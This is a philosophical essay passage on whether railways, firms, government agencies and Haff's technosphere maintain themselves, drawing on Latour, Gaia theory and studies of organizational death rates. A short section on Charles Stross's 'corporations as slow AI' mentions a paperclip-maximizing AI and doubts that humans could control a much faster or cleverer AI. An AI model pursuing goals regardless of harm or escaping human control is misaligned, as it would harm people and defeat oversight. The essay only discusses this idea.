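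To find out what a thing does, Latour imagines it gone and asks what people or other things would have to do instead. He says this measures its "role, or function", though he mentions the sociologist Harry Collins's warning about the dangers of such thought experiments. By this rule, as in the causal-role theories, a watch has a function no matter what maintains it, because without it the owner would have to keep asking the time.

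Latour does pay attention to maintenance. He notes that hinges need only a little oil once installed, while a porter may need as much supervision on his sixty-second day as on his first. In *Technology is Society Made Durable* (1991), he attributes the durability of social forces to artefacts, though he also complains of moralists who overlook the "throngs of humans necessary to keep a machine alive". But he doesn't ask whether the machine helps keep those humans alive in return, which closure would require.

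### Where the two approaches conflict

The closure procedure ends with a set of constraints and treats everything else as outside. Latour's description of the door has no such stopping point. The door closer can work only if visitors arrive, which takes maps, roads and some reason to visit. Latour, Schaffer and Gagliardi (2020) write more generally in *A Book of the Body Politic* that whenever someone studies an individual carefully, it turns out to lack clear-cut boundaries, and that the collective it belongs to doesn't seem to be more than its components.

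Actor-network theory treats people and things in the same terms, and the closure test likewise puts engineers and pumps on one list, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The test then also requires identifying which items on the list are maintained by the others. Starfish affected what happened in St Brieuc Bay, so they are actors in Callon's account, but a closed set would exclude them because nobody there maintained them.

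The deepest disagreement is about stability. Closure theorists use mutual maintenance to explain why a system lasts. For Callon and Latour, a stable whole is the result of continuing work by many actors, any of whom may stop. Mutual maintenance is also continuing work, so the two views are compatible up to this point. But the closure test begins by listing the constraints, and Callon thinks that the actors' identities are settled only as events unfold. In 1972, three biologists hypothesized that there was a group of fishermen who wanted to restock the bay. Anyone who had listed that group as a constraint would have had to remove it after fishermen raided the scallop reserve on Christmas Eve.

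### Gaia without a whole

In 2017 a meeting in Venice on the idea of the body politic brought Latour together with Timothy Lenton, an Earth system scientist. Latour and Lenton (2018), in *Extending the Domain of Freedom*, reject both the machine and the organism as models of Gaia. A machine has a designer outside it, and Gaia has none. They give three reasons why Gaia isn't an organism either:

- Animals eat organic matter, and plants exchange materials with their surroundings. Gaia recycles nearly all its material internally, and it has no other Gaias to interact with.
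- Gaia has no uniform interior. Most of the carbon and nitrogen in circulation has passed through living things, but the noble gases don't cycle through life at all.
- Life handles very little of the energy. The Earth absorbs about 120 petawatts of sunlight, of which living things capture roughly 0.1. The Gulf Stream alone carries almost one.

Gaia's boundaries also move. Life's influence has spread deeper into the crust and higher into the air over time, and what we need to include depends on the timescale we are studying. We can study the short-term effects of burning fossil fuels by including only the air, the ocean and living things, but over longer periods sedimentary rocks matter too. Latour and Lenton conclude that "there is one Gaia, but Gaia is not 'a whole'".

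These are good reasons not to call the Earth an animal. They are much weaker objections to the proposal that the Earth's biogeochemical cycles have closure of constraints, because closure requires neither a uniform interior nor neighbours. The energy figures even fit that proposal, since living things could direct flows powered by the sun, as a termite mound does.

Latour and Lenton still have to explain how the Earth regulates itself if there is no whole to do the regulating. They answer that several seemingly unconnected mechanisms work on different time scales. According to their *Gaia 2.0*, land and ocean absorb enough carbon over years to centuries to roughly halve the rate at which carbon dioxide builds up. Over millennia, dissolving carbonate sediments allow the ocean to store more of it. Over hundreds of thousands of years, the weathering of silicate rocks, which living things amplify,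 counteracts changes in temperature.

This doesn't yet explain why the mechanisms stabilize the climate instead of upsetting it. They think natural selection can help explain regulation only on small scales. For the planet they appeal to *sequential selection*, in which unstable combinations of life and climate soon give way to others, while stable ones last. They add *selection by survival*: the longer a stable combination lasts, the more chances it has to acquire features that help it last longer. Such crude processes would probably produce only crude control of the climate, and the ice ages suggest that the climate can be quite unstable. The recycling of nutrients is much more efficient, partly because ordinary natural selection can refine it locally, for instance within a forest.

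The explanation needs no controller, but in sequential selection a planet-wide combination of life and climate still lasts or gives way, and that combination seems rather like a whole. Latour and Lenton could reply that they deny only a whole that stands above its parts and assigns them their roles. Closure theorists don't need that kind of whole either, so the two sides disagree less than the slogan suggests.

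### A railway timetable

An invented railway makes it easier to compare the two approaches. Planners write a timetable that leaves the track free for repairs between one and four every morning, and drivers and signallers run the trains by it. Fares pay everyone's wages. The timetable counts as a constraint because it stays the same while a day's trains run, and the planners renew it every year. If we allow indirect dependence, the timetable, the track and the staff might well maintain one another.

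In March, a door on the 8:10 train starts to stick. The guard has to force it shut at every station, and the train arrives four minutes late. A signaller holds a connecting train for it. In May the planners add four minutes to the timetable, and the 8:10 is on time again.

Actor-network theory describes this episode well. The door's work passes to the guard, then partly to the signaller, and finally to the passengers, who spend four more minutes on the train every day. A diagram of the railway's organizational closure might be the same in May as in March, since the crews still maintain the door, the guard still works there and the planners still revise the timetable.

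An actor-network theorist can report that the guard thinks the door is malfunctioning in May and that the manager in charge of punctuality doesn't, but the theory provides no standard for deciding who is right.

Closure theorists claim to have a standard of failure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A self-maintaining system exists only as long as its parts do certain things, so a part that stops doing them is failing by that standard. If a railway's signals stop turning red, trains will collide, and the railway may lose its passengers and the staff who mend the signals.

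If a part has a function only while it contributes, a dead signal has no function and so can't malfunction. A closure theorist might answer that the railway still maintains the dead signal as one of several hundred, and that what the others do determines what it should do. That answer is harder to give for a part that is the only one of its kind. Judging faults by whether they threaten the railway's existence also misses most of what people complain about. The sticking door hardly threatens it, so by this measure the door is barely a fault, although any passenger would call it one.

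Actor-network theorists can reply that actors produce such standards too. In Callon's case, the number of attached larvae never reached Japanese levels, and somebody had to decide how many were enough. The biologists' colleagues accepted the result on condition that the biologists acknowledge earlier work. If a regulator starts counting trains as late after ten minutes instead of five, many trains that used to be late count as punctual. A door closer in perfect order gets in the way of someone moving furniture. Lenton and Latour criticize modern industry as poor engineering because it extracts materials such as phosphate much faster than they would normally reach the surface, but they too judge it by a goal they have chosen, a flourishing future for all life on the planet.

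The reply seems right about lateness and probably about most faults that people report, but it is less convincing about collisions. Managers can agree that a cracked rail is acceptable, but the next train may still come off it, just as the agreement at Brest didn't fill the collectors in later years. Even so, people have to choose the railway's survival as the standard. If a government replaces a little-used line with buses and finds the line's staff other jobs, a closure theorist can say that the system has ended, but not that this was a failure.

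### When the maintainers keep changing

The network description is the better choice when the maintainers keep changing and no set of them stays mutually dependent for long. The repair time scales in the closure test roughly indicate how long a set would need to last. If rails last thirty years but the arrangement for maintaining them changes every two, no arrangement lasts long enough to replace all its own parts once, so a diagram of this year's dependences would show a loop that is never completed.

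Suppose an earthquake wrecks the railway. Soldiers re-lay the track in the first week, foreign volunteers run the trains for two months, and a contractor takes over the signals and goes bankrupt. All of them help maintain the railway, but few depend on it. A judge would learn more by following who took over which job, and what broke between handovers, than by testing each month's arrangement for closure.

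However, a system may still be closed even if its members change, as the squid's glowing bacteria showed. Lenton and Latour likewise observe that in the networks of microbes that recycle the Earth's materials, the same roles have persisted while different organisms have filled them. Anyone judging whether a system is closed should therefore list roles instead of firms or people, and compare the lists from several years.

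Describing the railway as a network leaves open whether its machines have intrinsic functions. Five years after the earthquake, the railway may have its own workshops and regular crews again, and then the closure test would be worth running.

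## Corporations and bureaucracies put to the test

A manufacturing company usually has its own staff, machines and repair crew, so it should be easier to test for closure than a railway that depends on volunteers and passing contractors. In an invented firm whose 150 employees make electric kettles, the jobs, machines and legal documents all outlast a day's production, and something has to maintain each of them.

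### A kettle factory on paper

*Linking Autopoiesis to Homeostasis in Socio-Technical Systems* (Bider, Regev and Perjons, 2019) uses a diagram called the *fractal enterprise model*. It starts with the process that delivers something to customers, here making kettles, and adds the assets that process needs, such as workers and presses. Assets wear out or leave, so each needs further processes to acquire, maintain and retire it, and those processes need assets too. The paper's own example is a management consultancy that starts recruiting when several consultants leave, and each recruit then needs training.

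The diagram shows most of the arrows needed for the closure test. If a firm uses one asset in a process that acquires or maintains another, the first may be a constraint on which the second depends. Steel and cash are not constraints because the firm uses them up, although it can't last without either.

Since employees come and go, the list should name jobs instead of people:

| Constraint | Maintained directly, inside the firm, by | Needs from outside | Helps maintain |
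|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | Contracts | Schools, food, housing | Contracts |
| Toolmakers | Contracts, presses | Schools, food, housing | Presses |
| Press operators | Contracts, presses | Schools, food, housing | Presses |
| Presses | Toolmakers, operators | Spare parts | Toolmakers, operators |
| Contracts | Office staff | Courts | All staff |
| Charter | Nothing | Registrar, company law | Contracts |
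| Brand | Nothing | Customers' memories, trademark office | Customers' loyalty |

Apprentices learn the job by working on the presses, so the presses help maintain the workforce that runs them. Employment contracts keep people in their posts, and the charter, the company's founding document, determines who may sign those contracts. The office files an annual return, but the registrar performs the last step in keeping the company on the register.

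The charter and the brand are removed at step 4. The other five constraints have overall closure, but they split into two closed sets: office staff and contracts, and toolmakers, operators and presses. This split reveals a real gap, whereas a similar one in the automated town looked like an accident of the definition. The office maintains the workshop through contracts, but nothing on the list shows the workshop maintaining the office, so the firm resembles the Earth and the Moon base.

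The list leaves out what the kettles do for the firm. The only contribution it lists for the presses is that people learn to work them, which is not why anyone buys a press.

### Customers as part of the firm

Bider and colleagues point out that what they call a firm's "body" may include customers and suppliers it doesn't fully control. The closure test is stricter, because it also requires the firm to help maintain them. A kettle company maintains its *customer base*, the population of shops and households that keep buying its kettles, even though it doesn't keep individual customers alive. Those customers come and go, but the base stays much the same over the time it takes to sell a week's output.

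Adding the customer base closes the gap. The presses make kettles that keep customers coming back, and their payments cover the wages that keep the office staffed. The office renews the contracts of the toolmakers, who repair the presses. The brand rejoins the set because it helps keep customers, and the charter rejoins it because the office files an annual return that helps keep the charter in force.

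Most of these new links are indirect, because customers decide whether to buy again. The firm therefore passes the looser test but fails the one that requires direct dependence. By the looser test, its presses have the intrinsic function of making kettles.

The company that builds the presses is outside the kettle firm's system if it has hundreds of other buyers and losing this one would barely affect it. Courts and schools are also outside, because they depend on taxes from firms in general, as an organ depends on its cells in general. The kettle firm could therefore be a closed system nested in a national economy.

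The presses could also lose their function without breaking down. Suppose the firm sells them and puts its brand on imported kettles. The customers, office, contracts, brand and charter could still maintain one another. According to Bider and colleagues, whether such a firm has kept its identity depends on the observer, and an outside bookkeeper might say it has. The closure test gives a more definite result for the presses, which are no longer part of the system.

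### Agencies without customers

A government agency usually gets its money from a legislature, so its work has to win political support instead of sales. If it serves farmers well and they lobby for its budget, the agency and its supporters maintain each other. But legislators can still end this arrangement by refusing to fund the agency, as a new Republican majority in Congress did with the US Bureau of Mines in 1995. According to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010), the bureau was gone within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs.

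Political scientists long thought that government agencies very rarely closed. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) is the best-known test of this belief. Boin and colleagues report that only 15% of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, or about 0.3% a year if the risk was constant.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them had ended by 1997. The paper gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so about 3.8% of agencies ended each year, roughly twelve times Kaufman's rate.

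Part of the difference comes from the samples. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1940 could not appear in Kaufman's study, and any agency that existed in 1923 had already survived its early years. Kaufman admitted that his selection favoured continuity. He also studied only agencies inside executive departments, which may be less likely to close than independent ones.

The two men also counted different events as deaths. For Kaufman, an organization lived as long as it kept a continuous boundary around its members. Lewis counted it as dead if its name, location and functions all changed, even if some of its staff and work carried on. In 1949, for example, the National Archives moved into another agency, with a new name and new duties. Lewis counted the result as a new agency, but Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues disagree in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival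 of Public Organizations?* because it kept the same leader, building and staff.

*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017), a review of this research, finds that scholars who study political control tend to count more changes as deaths. Kaufman's definition is better for judging organizational closure, because if the same archivists went on repairing the same shelves and training their successors, the system continued under another name.

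Lewis also examined why agencies end. An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it began. Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action. Lewis suggests that statutory agencies are better able to win allies on the committees that fund them, which is the loop through political support. But abolishing them also takes an act of Congress, which could explain the difference without any loop.

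The party in power when an agency is created may also be in power when it closes. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organizations that began during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Sixteen still existed in 2007, and 83% of the others ended while Democrats held both the presidency and Congress. Many ended early, with nineteen lasting five years or less, while twenty lasted at least fifty. An agency that survives its first decade or so may have gained supporters whom it helps to maintain, or it may simply have been doing work that every government needs.

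### How fast companies die

The best figures for companies come from *The mortality of companies*, in which Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped doing so. Companies had a half-life of about ten years, whatever their age or industry.

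To convert this into a yearly death rate, let *s* be the share of companies that survive one year. After ten years the share is *s*¹⁰, which must equal one half. So *s* is about 0.933, and about 6.7% of companies die each year. Estimates of the half-life ranged from 7.0 to 11.9 years depending on the method, which correspond to yearly death rates of 9.4% and 5.6%. The shortest estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out companies still alive at the end of the study.

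British data fit a ten-year half-life quite well. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) describes a study of 1,513 companies listed in London in 1948, of which 19 were still listed 70 years later. A ten-year half-life would leave about 12. Survival was better than usual just after the war, when the government restricted takeovers.

Few of these deaths resemble the death of an animal. In the North American data, mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of them, while bankruptcy caused 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. If only bankruptcies and liquidations count as clear failures, about 0.5% of companies fail in a given year. Another 28% of deaths are classed as "other" and may include more failures. After a takeover, the kettle factory might run as before, with the same toolmakers repairing the same presses. Kongo Gumi, founded in Japan in 578 and often called the oldest company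 in the world, ended in 2006 when another corporation bought its assets.

### What a steady death rate implies

An old person is much more likely to die within the year than a young adult, because bodies accumulate damage they can't repair. Daepp and colleagues found that companies differ in this respect, since a firm that had been listed for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten. This finding alone doesn't show that companies renew themselves better than bodies do.

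But radioactive atoms also decay at a rate that doesn't depend on their age, and they maintain nothing. Similarly, if customers in a busy café drop 5% of the glasses every year, an old glass is at no more risk than a new one, because the glasses break from being dropped and not from wear. Takeovers might work this way too, since a buyer may want a company for reasons unrelated to its condition.

A steady rate could therefore occur whether companies maintain themselves very well or not at all. It is evidence against the idea that most companies die of slowly accumulating damage. But as with the electricity utility, we can't tell from a company's survival who replaced its worn-out machines.

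The average can also hide ageing. Suppose half of all new companies are fragile, with a yearly risk of 10%, and half are sturdy, with a risk of 4%. The average is 7%. After some decades nearly all the fragile companies have gone. If the risk to the sturdy ones has meanwhile risen to 7%, the average is unchanged, although every surviving company has aged. Companies do seem to differ in this way, since Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when first listed tended to last longer. They also acknowledge that their rate can't easily explain the firms in Japan and Europe that are hundreds of years old.

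### Accounts that people serve

Death rates also don't show whether a firm is autopoietic. Bider and colleagues note that Milan Zeleny and his group think social systems pass all six questions of the 1974 key, while the organization theorist Lucio Biggiero argues that firms are not autopoietic. In Zeleny's scheme, a system produces new components and then bonds them into its structure, which Bider and colleagues compare to recruiting and then training staff.

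The systems theorist Fenton Robb was more worried about accounting than about whole firms. Around 1990 he suggested that accounting might be turning into a self-producing system that governs the people who supposedly use it. Accounts do have a circular structure, since each year's closing balances are the next year's opening balances and every entry has to agree with others. A company also takes little notice of events that nobody can enter in its books.

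The kettle firm could suffer from this. Its accounts record apprentices as a cost but don't record the skill they gain at the presses. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may therefore stop taking apprentices. The accounts will improve for several years, until the last toolmakers retire and nobody can repair the presses.

That would be a serious failure of self-maintenance, but it wouldn't show that accounting produces itself. Bookkeepers and software make the entries, just as people make the payments in Luhmann's economy. People's pay and promotion depend on the figures, and that is enough to support Robb's worry.

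### Decisions that no majority wants

Writers in another tradition ask whether a company can be an *agent*, something that has beliefs and aims and acts on them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that it can, because of how groups reach decisions. Suppose the kettle firm's three directors agree to buy a new press only if the old one will fail within a year and the firm can afford a replacement.

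| Director | Will it fail? | Can we afford one? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority is not, because it accepts both reasons for buying the press and still refuses to buy it. The board can avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and accepting whatever follows. It will then buy the press, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group that uses such a procedure can have a point of view that isn't simply the sum of its members' views.

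This argument is not about maintenance. A committee could meet the conditions for agency for years while other people supplied its members, budget and room. A forest might have closure, in the looser sense, without deciding anything. So if the kettle company is an agent, that is a reason to hold it responsible for what it does, but not a reason to say that its presses have an intrinsic function.

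Lenartowicz, Weinbaum and Braathen (2016), in *Social systems*, also hold that organizations are literally agents, but they follow Luhmann in treating communications as an organization's parts. Their example is NASA. The astronaut Alan Shepard said "A-OK full go" at his launch in 1961, and people have repeated and reinterpreted the phrase ever since. On their view, long sequences of such communications can form an agent with its own identity. But idioms and nursery rhymes also persist through repetition, so such persistence is not enough to establish an agent. List and Pettit at least identify what else might be needed, which is a way of keeping the group's judgements consistent.

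### Corporations as slow AI

In a 2017 talk in Leipzig, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations an old and slow form of artificial intelligence. People design them, they follow rules, and they pursue goals that may not belong to anyone inside them. He compared them to the imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and keeps making them regardless of the consequences. A company's equivalent is making money, which it needs as an animal needs to breathe.

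The vote about the press shows that a company can make a decision most of its directors reject. It is harder to show that a company has a lasting goal nobody in it holds. Every employee of the kettle firm may want only a salary and a quiet life while the firm sells more kettles each year. But this could happen because the firms that made too little money have closed, leaving those that happened to make enough. Survival also doesn't seem to require endless expansion, since eight of the nineteen survivors in the British study grew more slowly than the economy.

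One reply to Stross is that a company thinks only as fast and as well as its staff. A thousand engineers can work on different parts of a design at once, and together they know more than any one of them could. But every idea has to occur to somebody, and a board that meets once a month can't respond in a second. These limits are a good reason not to infer from our experience with companies that we could control a much faster or cleverer AI. They don't refute Stross's main point, since he already calls corporations slow, and a slow agent can still pursue a goal that harms people. The reply also becomes weaker as firms let software set prices and order materials without human approval.

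Another reply is that the law can dissolve a corporation. This is true, as the kettle firm's charter shows, because the firm can't keep itself on the register if the registrar removes it. But something that is easy to destroy can still maintain itself, as a dog does even though a vet can put it down. Stross's comparison depends on whether people use this power. The Bureau of Mines shows that they sometimes do, and quickly. But the Reagan administration came to office promising to cut back the bureaucracy and, according to Boin and colleagues, abolished no New Deal organizations.

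Dissolving a company may also change less than it seems to. If a court wound up the kettle firm, a competitor could buy the presses and the brand, hire the toolmakers, and be selling the same kettles to the same shops within a few months.

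## The technosphere put to the test

If the kettle firm closes, a competitor may take over its presses and toolmakers and keep both working. The system that maintains them may therefore be larger than any firm, or even any country. The largest candidate is the *technosphere*, the worldwide system of technology together with the people and institutions that run it. Its best-known theorist, the American geologist Peter Haff, argued in "Technology as a Geological Phenomenon" (2013) that technology has become a global system comparable to the biosphere and that people are now among its parts. If the technosphere is closed, nobody has to decide which foreign suppliers to include, because it contains them all.

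The word "technosphere" is older than Haff's theory. Environmental History Now's *Rethinking Incomplete Metaphors for the Earth System* (2026) dates the idea to the 1960s, when the technology writer Wil Lepkowski was one of the first to write about it, and notes that dystopian visions have regularly accompanied it since. Haff wanted a more neutral, physical concept.

### A new sphere of the Earth

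Geologists divide the Earth into spheres of air, water, rock and life. Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, reports that Haff thinks these spheres share five properties: each spans the globe, takes resources from the others, leaves the older spheres working, recycles its materials and runs without anyone's control.

Technology clearly has the first two properties. Roads, cables and governments reach almost everywhere, and factories take in ore, water and oxygen. Haff counts domestic animals as technological parts built from the biosphere's DNA. For now, technology also leaves the older spheres working, but it recycles very little.

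The technosphere also needs abundant energy. Without that energy, mines, fertilizer plants and cargo ships would stop, and most people would soon run short of food. Haff therefore expects policies to fail or take effect slowly if they consider only human well-being and ignore technology's need for energy.

Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, summarizes how the system works in six rules:

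1. **Inaccessibility.** The large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence their human parts. A national grid, for example, affects a householder only through things like a socket, a meter and a bill.
2. **Impotence.** Most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. A government rarely changes its policy because one person complains, although a saboteur might black out part of a grid.
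3. **Control.** Nobody can control a technological system that has more kinds of behaviour than they do. Officers can command a warship because its designers fitted it to what a crew can handle, but nobody designed the technosphere.
4. **Reciprocity.** People can interact directly only with systems of their own size, such as a phone or a car, and not with a microchip or the whole technosphere.
5. **Performance.** Most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere going, such as driving a lorry or repairing a road.
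6. **Provision.** The technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and do that work, for instance by supplying them with food.

The rules of inaccessibility, impotence, control and reciprocity would apply equally to the weather, which has far more kinds of behaviour than any forecaster and doesn't change when people object to it. They may explain why people feel powerless, but they don't show that the technosphere maintains itself.

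Performance and provision are more relevant because they resemble C1 and C2, the conditions that a part helps maintain the system and that the system maintains the part. Haff (2018), in *3.5 The Rule of Provision*, describes them as a feedback loop. One of his examples is a button on a student's shirt. The button helps hold the shirt together, and the shirt provides strong thread and a buttonhole of the right size. But a shirt can't sew a button back on, so provision can require much less than maintenance.

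### A purpose that cars would share

In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) adds a "Rule of Agency", which he traces to a 2016 paper. Under this rule, every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival, although this doesn't make the system conscious. In a published conversation with the media philosopher Erich Hörl, Haff says that the technosphere depends "completely on human functionality" but is "trying to survive".

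Haff (2018), in *4.1 What is a part?*, defines a system as a set of entities that use up energy by acting together in a way that tends to sustain their joint behaviour. His example is a car. By his rule a car has the purpose of surviving, and a running watch presumably does too, so the rule can't distinguish a watch from a tree. This isn't intrinsic purpose in the sense organizational theorists have in mind, so the closure test is still needed.

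Haff also argues that the technosphere acts as if it were trying to survive, since otherwise it would no longer exist. A candle flame also lasts only as long as it burns wax, yet its components have no functions on the organizational account. Haff treats self-production as a further question, which depends on the kind of feedback the parts receive from the system.

### How much of it anyone maintains

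The answer depends first on what "technosphere" covers. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the buildings, infrastructure, machinery and other artifacts that people have created. By this definition, the technosphere fails the test for nearly the same reason as the watch, because people, who are outside it, do most of the repairs. Haff includes most of the world's people, along with crops, farm soils, corporations and legal treatises, so his version has a chance of passing.

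Estimates of the technosphere's mass also depend on the definition. *Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere* (2017), by Jan Zalasiewicz, Haff and others, gives a preliminary figure of 30 trillion tonnes, which includes farmland and a growing layer of discarded material. Galbraith and colleagues estimate about one trillion tonnes.

A 2020 study by Emily Elhacham and colleagues gives an estimate close to the lower figure. According to National Geographic, it found that human-made mass grew from 35 billion tons at the start of the twentieth century to about 1.1 trillion, and was increasing by 30 billion a year. According to Scientific American, this mass overtook that of all living things in 2020, give or take six years, and has doubled every 20 years since 1900. The totals suggest slightly slower growth on average, with about five doublings in 120 years, or one every 24 years.

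These figures measure how much people have made, but not how much of it anyone maintains or what it does for them. The closure test excludes a landfill, however heavy, if it does not help to maintain anything. It would also exclude thousands of tonnes of rubble from a demolished factory, but might include a small machine that makes replacement bearings.

A commenter on Haff's post about parts, almost certainly the sociologist Bronislaw Szerszynski (Haff calls him Bron), describes an approach closer to this. He likes autopoiesis because a self-producing system determines its own parts, which may differ from the ones an observer would list. He and Andy Jarvis therefore estimated the technosphere's mass from its flows of energy and material, and got a smaller figure than Zalasiewicz and Haff did. He attributes the difference to things that people count as part of the technosphere but that its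 own workings do not include.

Haff guesses that they left out whatever the technosphere uses but didn't produce, such as the basic ingredients of farm soil. The closure test would include the soil. Farmers who drain and fertilize a field every year help to maintain its soil even though they didn't make it, and the soil helps to feed them.

### What recycling has to do with closure

Haff classes the technosphere as a geological sphere only provisionally, because it recycles so little. He argues that on a planet with almost no matter coming in or going out, any system that consumes materials must eventually recycle its waste or rely on other systems to do so. Otherwise the waste builds up until the system works badly. He suggests that technology may recycle poorly because it is new, and that its material loops may close in time.

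Nobody seems to dispute that the technosphere recycles little. *Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere* describes its discarded layer as "only in small part recycled". Some figures for waste need checking. Mendes estimates that thirty megacities with New York's waste output would generate more than a trillion tons a year, but at his figure of 20 million tons for New York, the total would be 600 million tons.

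However, organizational closure depends on what maintains a system's constraints, not on whether its matter is recycled. A workshop that replaces a worn lead screw in its lathe maintains the lathe equally well whether the new screw's steel comes from scrap or from freshly mined ore. Animals have organizational closure, yet they leave most of their waste for bacteria, fungi and plants to recycle. Haff's concession therefore doesn't count against closure. Perfect recycling wouldn't establish closure either, since the water cycle recycles its material almost perfectly without being organizationally closed.

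Waste still affects how long closure can last. A mouse in a sealed jar keeps repairing its tissues until it has used up most of the oxygen. The technosphere could similarly maintain itself for a century or two while its waste damages the soils and climate it depends on. Whether that is long enough depends on how often its parts need repair or replacement, because a system that lasts two hundred years can replace its pumps and rails several times.

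Waste also affects whether the technosphere could be part of a larger closed system. Turner (2025), in *Differentiating the Concepts of Biosphere, Technosphere, and Technobiosphere*, writes that the biosphere helps maintain the global cycles of elements and the climate, while the technosphere disrupts them. So even if Gaia is closed, the technosphere as a whole is not currently one of its functional parts. Turner uses "technobiosphere" for a possible future fusion of the biosphere and technosphere.

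### Whether the technosphere maintains its people

Haff supports his claim about provision with the growth of the human population. According to organism-zero's essay *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere*, which quotes him at length, he estimates that about 10 million people lived before technology, compared with nearly 10 billion today. He infers that about 999 of every 1,000 people owe their existence to technological systems.

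This comparison shows that population and technology grew together, but more people can invent and build more things, so population growth probably caused some of the growth in technology. Neither the comparison nor Butler's story of people losing all their machines can show which technologies keep people alive and which merely appeared during the same centuries.

Synthetic fertilizer is better evidence. Factories use the Haber-Bosch process to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertilizer. Haff cites an estimate that this process is responsible for about 40% of the protein people eat. If the factories stopped, crops would shrink within a few harvests, and the workers who run the factories and mend their pipelines might go hungry. The factories and their workers therefore help keep each other going. But the workers depend on the factories only indirectly, so this loop, like the town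 and its pump, passes only the looser test.

Not everything in Haff's technosphere belongs to such a loop. He includes artworks, for instance, and a museum may spend a great deal on preserving a painting that brings in enough visitors to pay the restorers. But a forgotten painting in an attic doesn't help maintain anyone, so it is outside the loop, like the watch in the drawer.

Haff also thinks a system provides for its parts in return for their performance, so it can be expected to stop providing for a part that no longer supports it. In his 2014 paper, he writes that from the technosphere's point of view, people who are homeless or too sick to work are "broken parts". But many countries pay pensions to people who will never work again. Haff could answer that the promise of a pension encourages younger people to work. That may be true, but if supporting people who work and supporting people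 who don't both count as evidence for the rule, it's hard to see what could count against it.

### One system or many

The technosphere could also maintain its people without being a single system. *Does the technosphere exist?* (technosphere.blog, 2025) compares it to the cryosphere, the frozen parts of the Earth's surface. Ice covers both Greenland and Antarctica, but the two are not connected in the way the parts of the biosphere are. Technology might likewise be everywhere without forming one connected whole. Haff's example of the technosphere's global reach, the modern state, shows only that states have spread around the world, not that they maintain one another.

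Two-way trade is not enough to make regions part of the same organizationally closed system. In a hypothetical world of three regions, North makes electrical transformers for all three, South makes fertilizer for all three, and East buys both and sells carpets. North's farms need South's fertilizer, and South's fertilizer plants need North's transformers, so the two regions help maintain each other. East's carpets maintain nothing in North or South, so East is outside the system those two form, even though it trades with both.

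The length of observation also matters. If East lost both suppliers, it would miss the fertilizer at the next harvest, but its transformers might last forty years. A five-year trade embargo could therefore make a region look much more self-sufficient than it is. A fairer test would be to suppose that the region's borders stay closed until its longest-lasting equipment has worn out, and ask what it could not replace. If it could replace everything, it is a closed system even though it trades.

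The real world is probably a mixture. Most regions can repair their own roads and water pipes, but few can make advanced computer chips. The chip factories have customers all over the world, so losing one small region would hardly affect them, just as losing one patient hardly affects a clinic. That region would depend on the global system without being one of its constraints. A region with the only factory of some essential kind would be a constraint, like the village's one engineer.

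The best evidence of repair also comes from below the global level. Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* points out that millions of people work full-time maintaining infrastructure, and that when part of a power grid fails, people and automatic equipment work quickly to restore it. This is good evidence that a grid and its crews sustain each other. But the crews who restore a grid in one country usually have little to do with a grid on another continent.

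Bruce Clarke, a scholar of literature and science, objects in *Humanizing the Technosphere* (Gaian Systems, 2019) that Haff gives no account of the technosphere's "operational closure". Clarke uses the term to mean the boundedness a system needs to be autonomous. He is right that Haff gives no such account. Haff says the technosphere persists and that its parts support it, but he doesn't trace which parts maintain which others across the planet. Until somebody does, several overlapping regional systems are at least as likely as a single global one.

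Clarke concludes that people must therefore take responsibility for how technology develops. They may well have to, but that responsibility doesn't depend on closure. The kettle firm's directors are responsible for what the firm makes whether or not it is organizationally closed.

### Who makes the choices

The economist and philosopher Carsten Herrmann-Pillath, who has corresponded with Haff, rejects the idea that people control the technosphere. A 2025 post on technosphere.blog, apparently his, calls the impression of human control a "pre-scientific delusion". According to the post, evolutionary economists often compare technological change to biological evolution, with people supplying the mutations. But an engineer who redesigns a pump usually knows what was wrong with the old one, whereas mutations occur whether or not they would be useful.

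The post also suggests reversing the old idea that tools extend the body and seeing people as extensions of their artefacts. Since both descriptions are possible, the reversal doesn't show whether people or artefacts are in control. The post makes a more substantial claim when it says that the technosphere became autonomous only with capitalism, which makes people act as the system requires, for example in factories that run on strict accounting. On this view, we know the technosphere exists because some people struggle against it. But people also struggle against landlords and invading armies, so their resistance is evidence of power over them, not of a worldwide system that maintains itself.

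If capitalism is the cause, then companies, property laws and governments play a large part in what the technosphere does. Critics object that the word "technosphere" obscures this, because "the technosphere needs more energy" sounds like a fact of physics, while "the company decided to build another refinery" leads readers to ask who decided and who gained. In *Metamorphosis of the technosphere*, Renn similarly warns against crediting agency to an almost divine power such as Fate or Nature, and he attributes people's inability to influence large systems partly to inequalities of power. Haff's rule of impotence applies only to "most humans", so a minister or the head of an oil company may be an exception.

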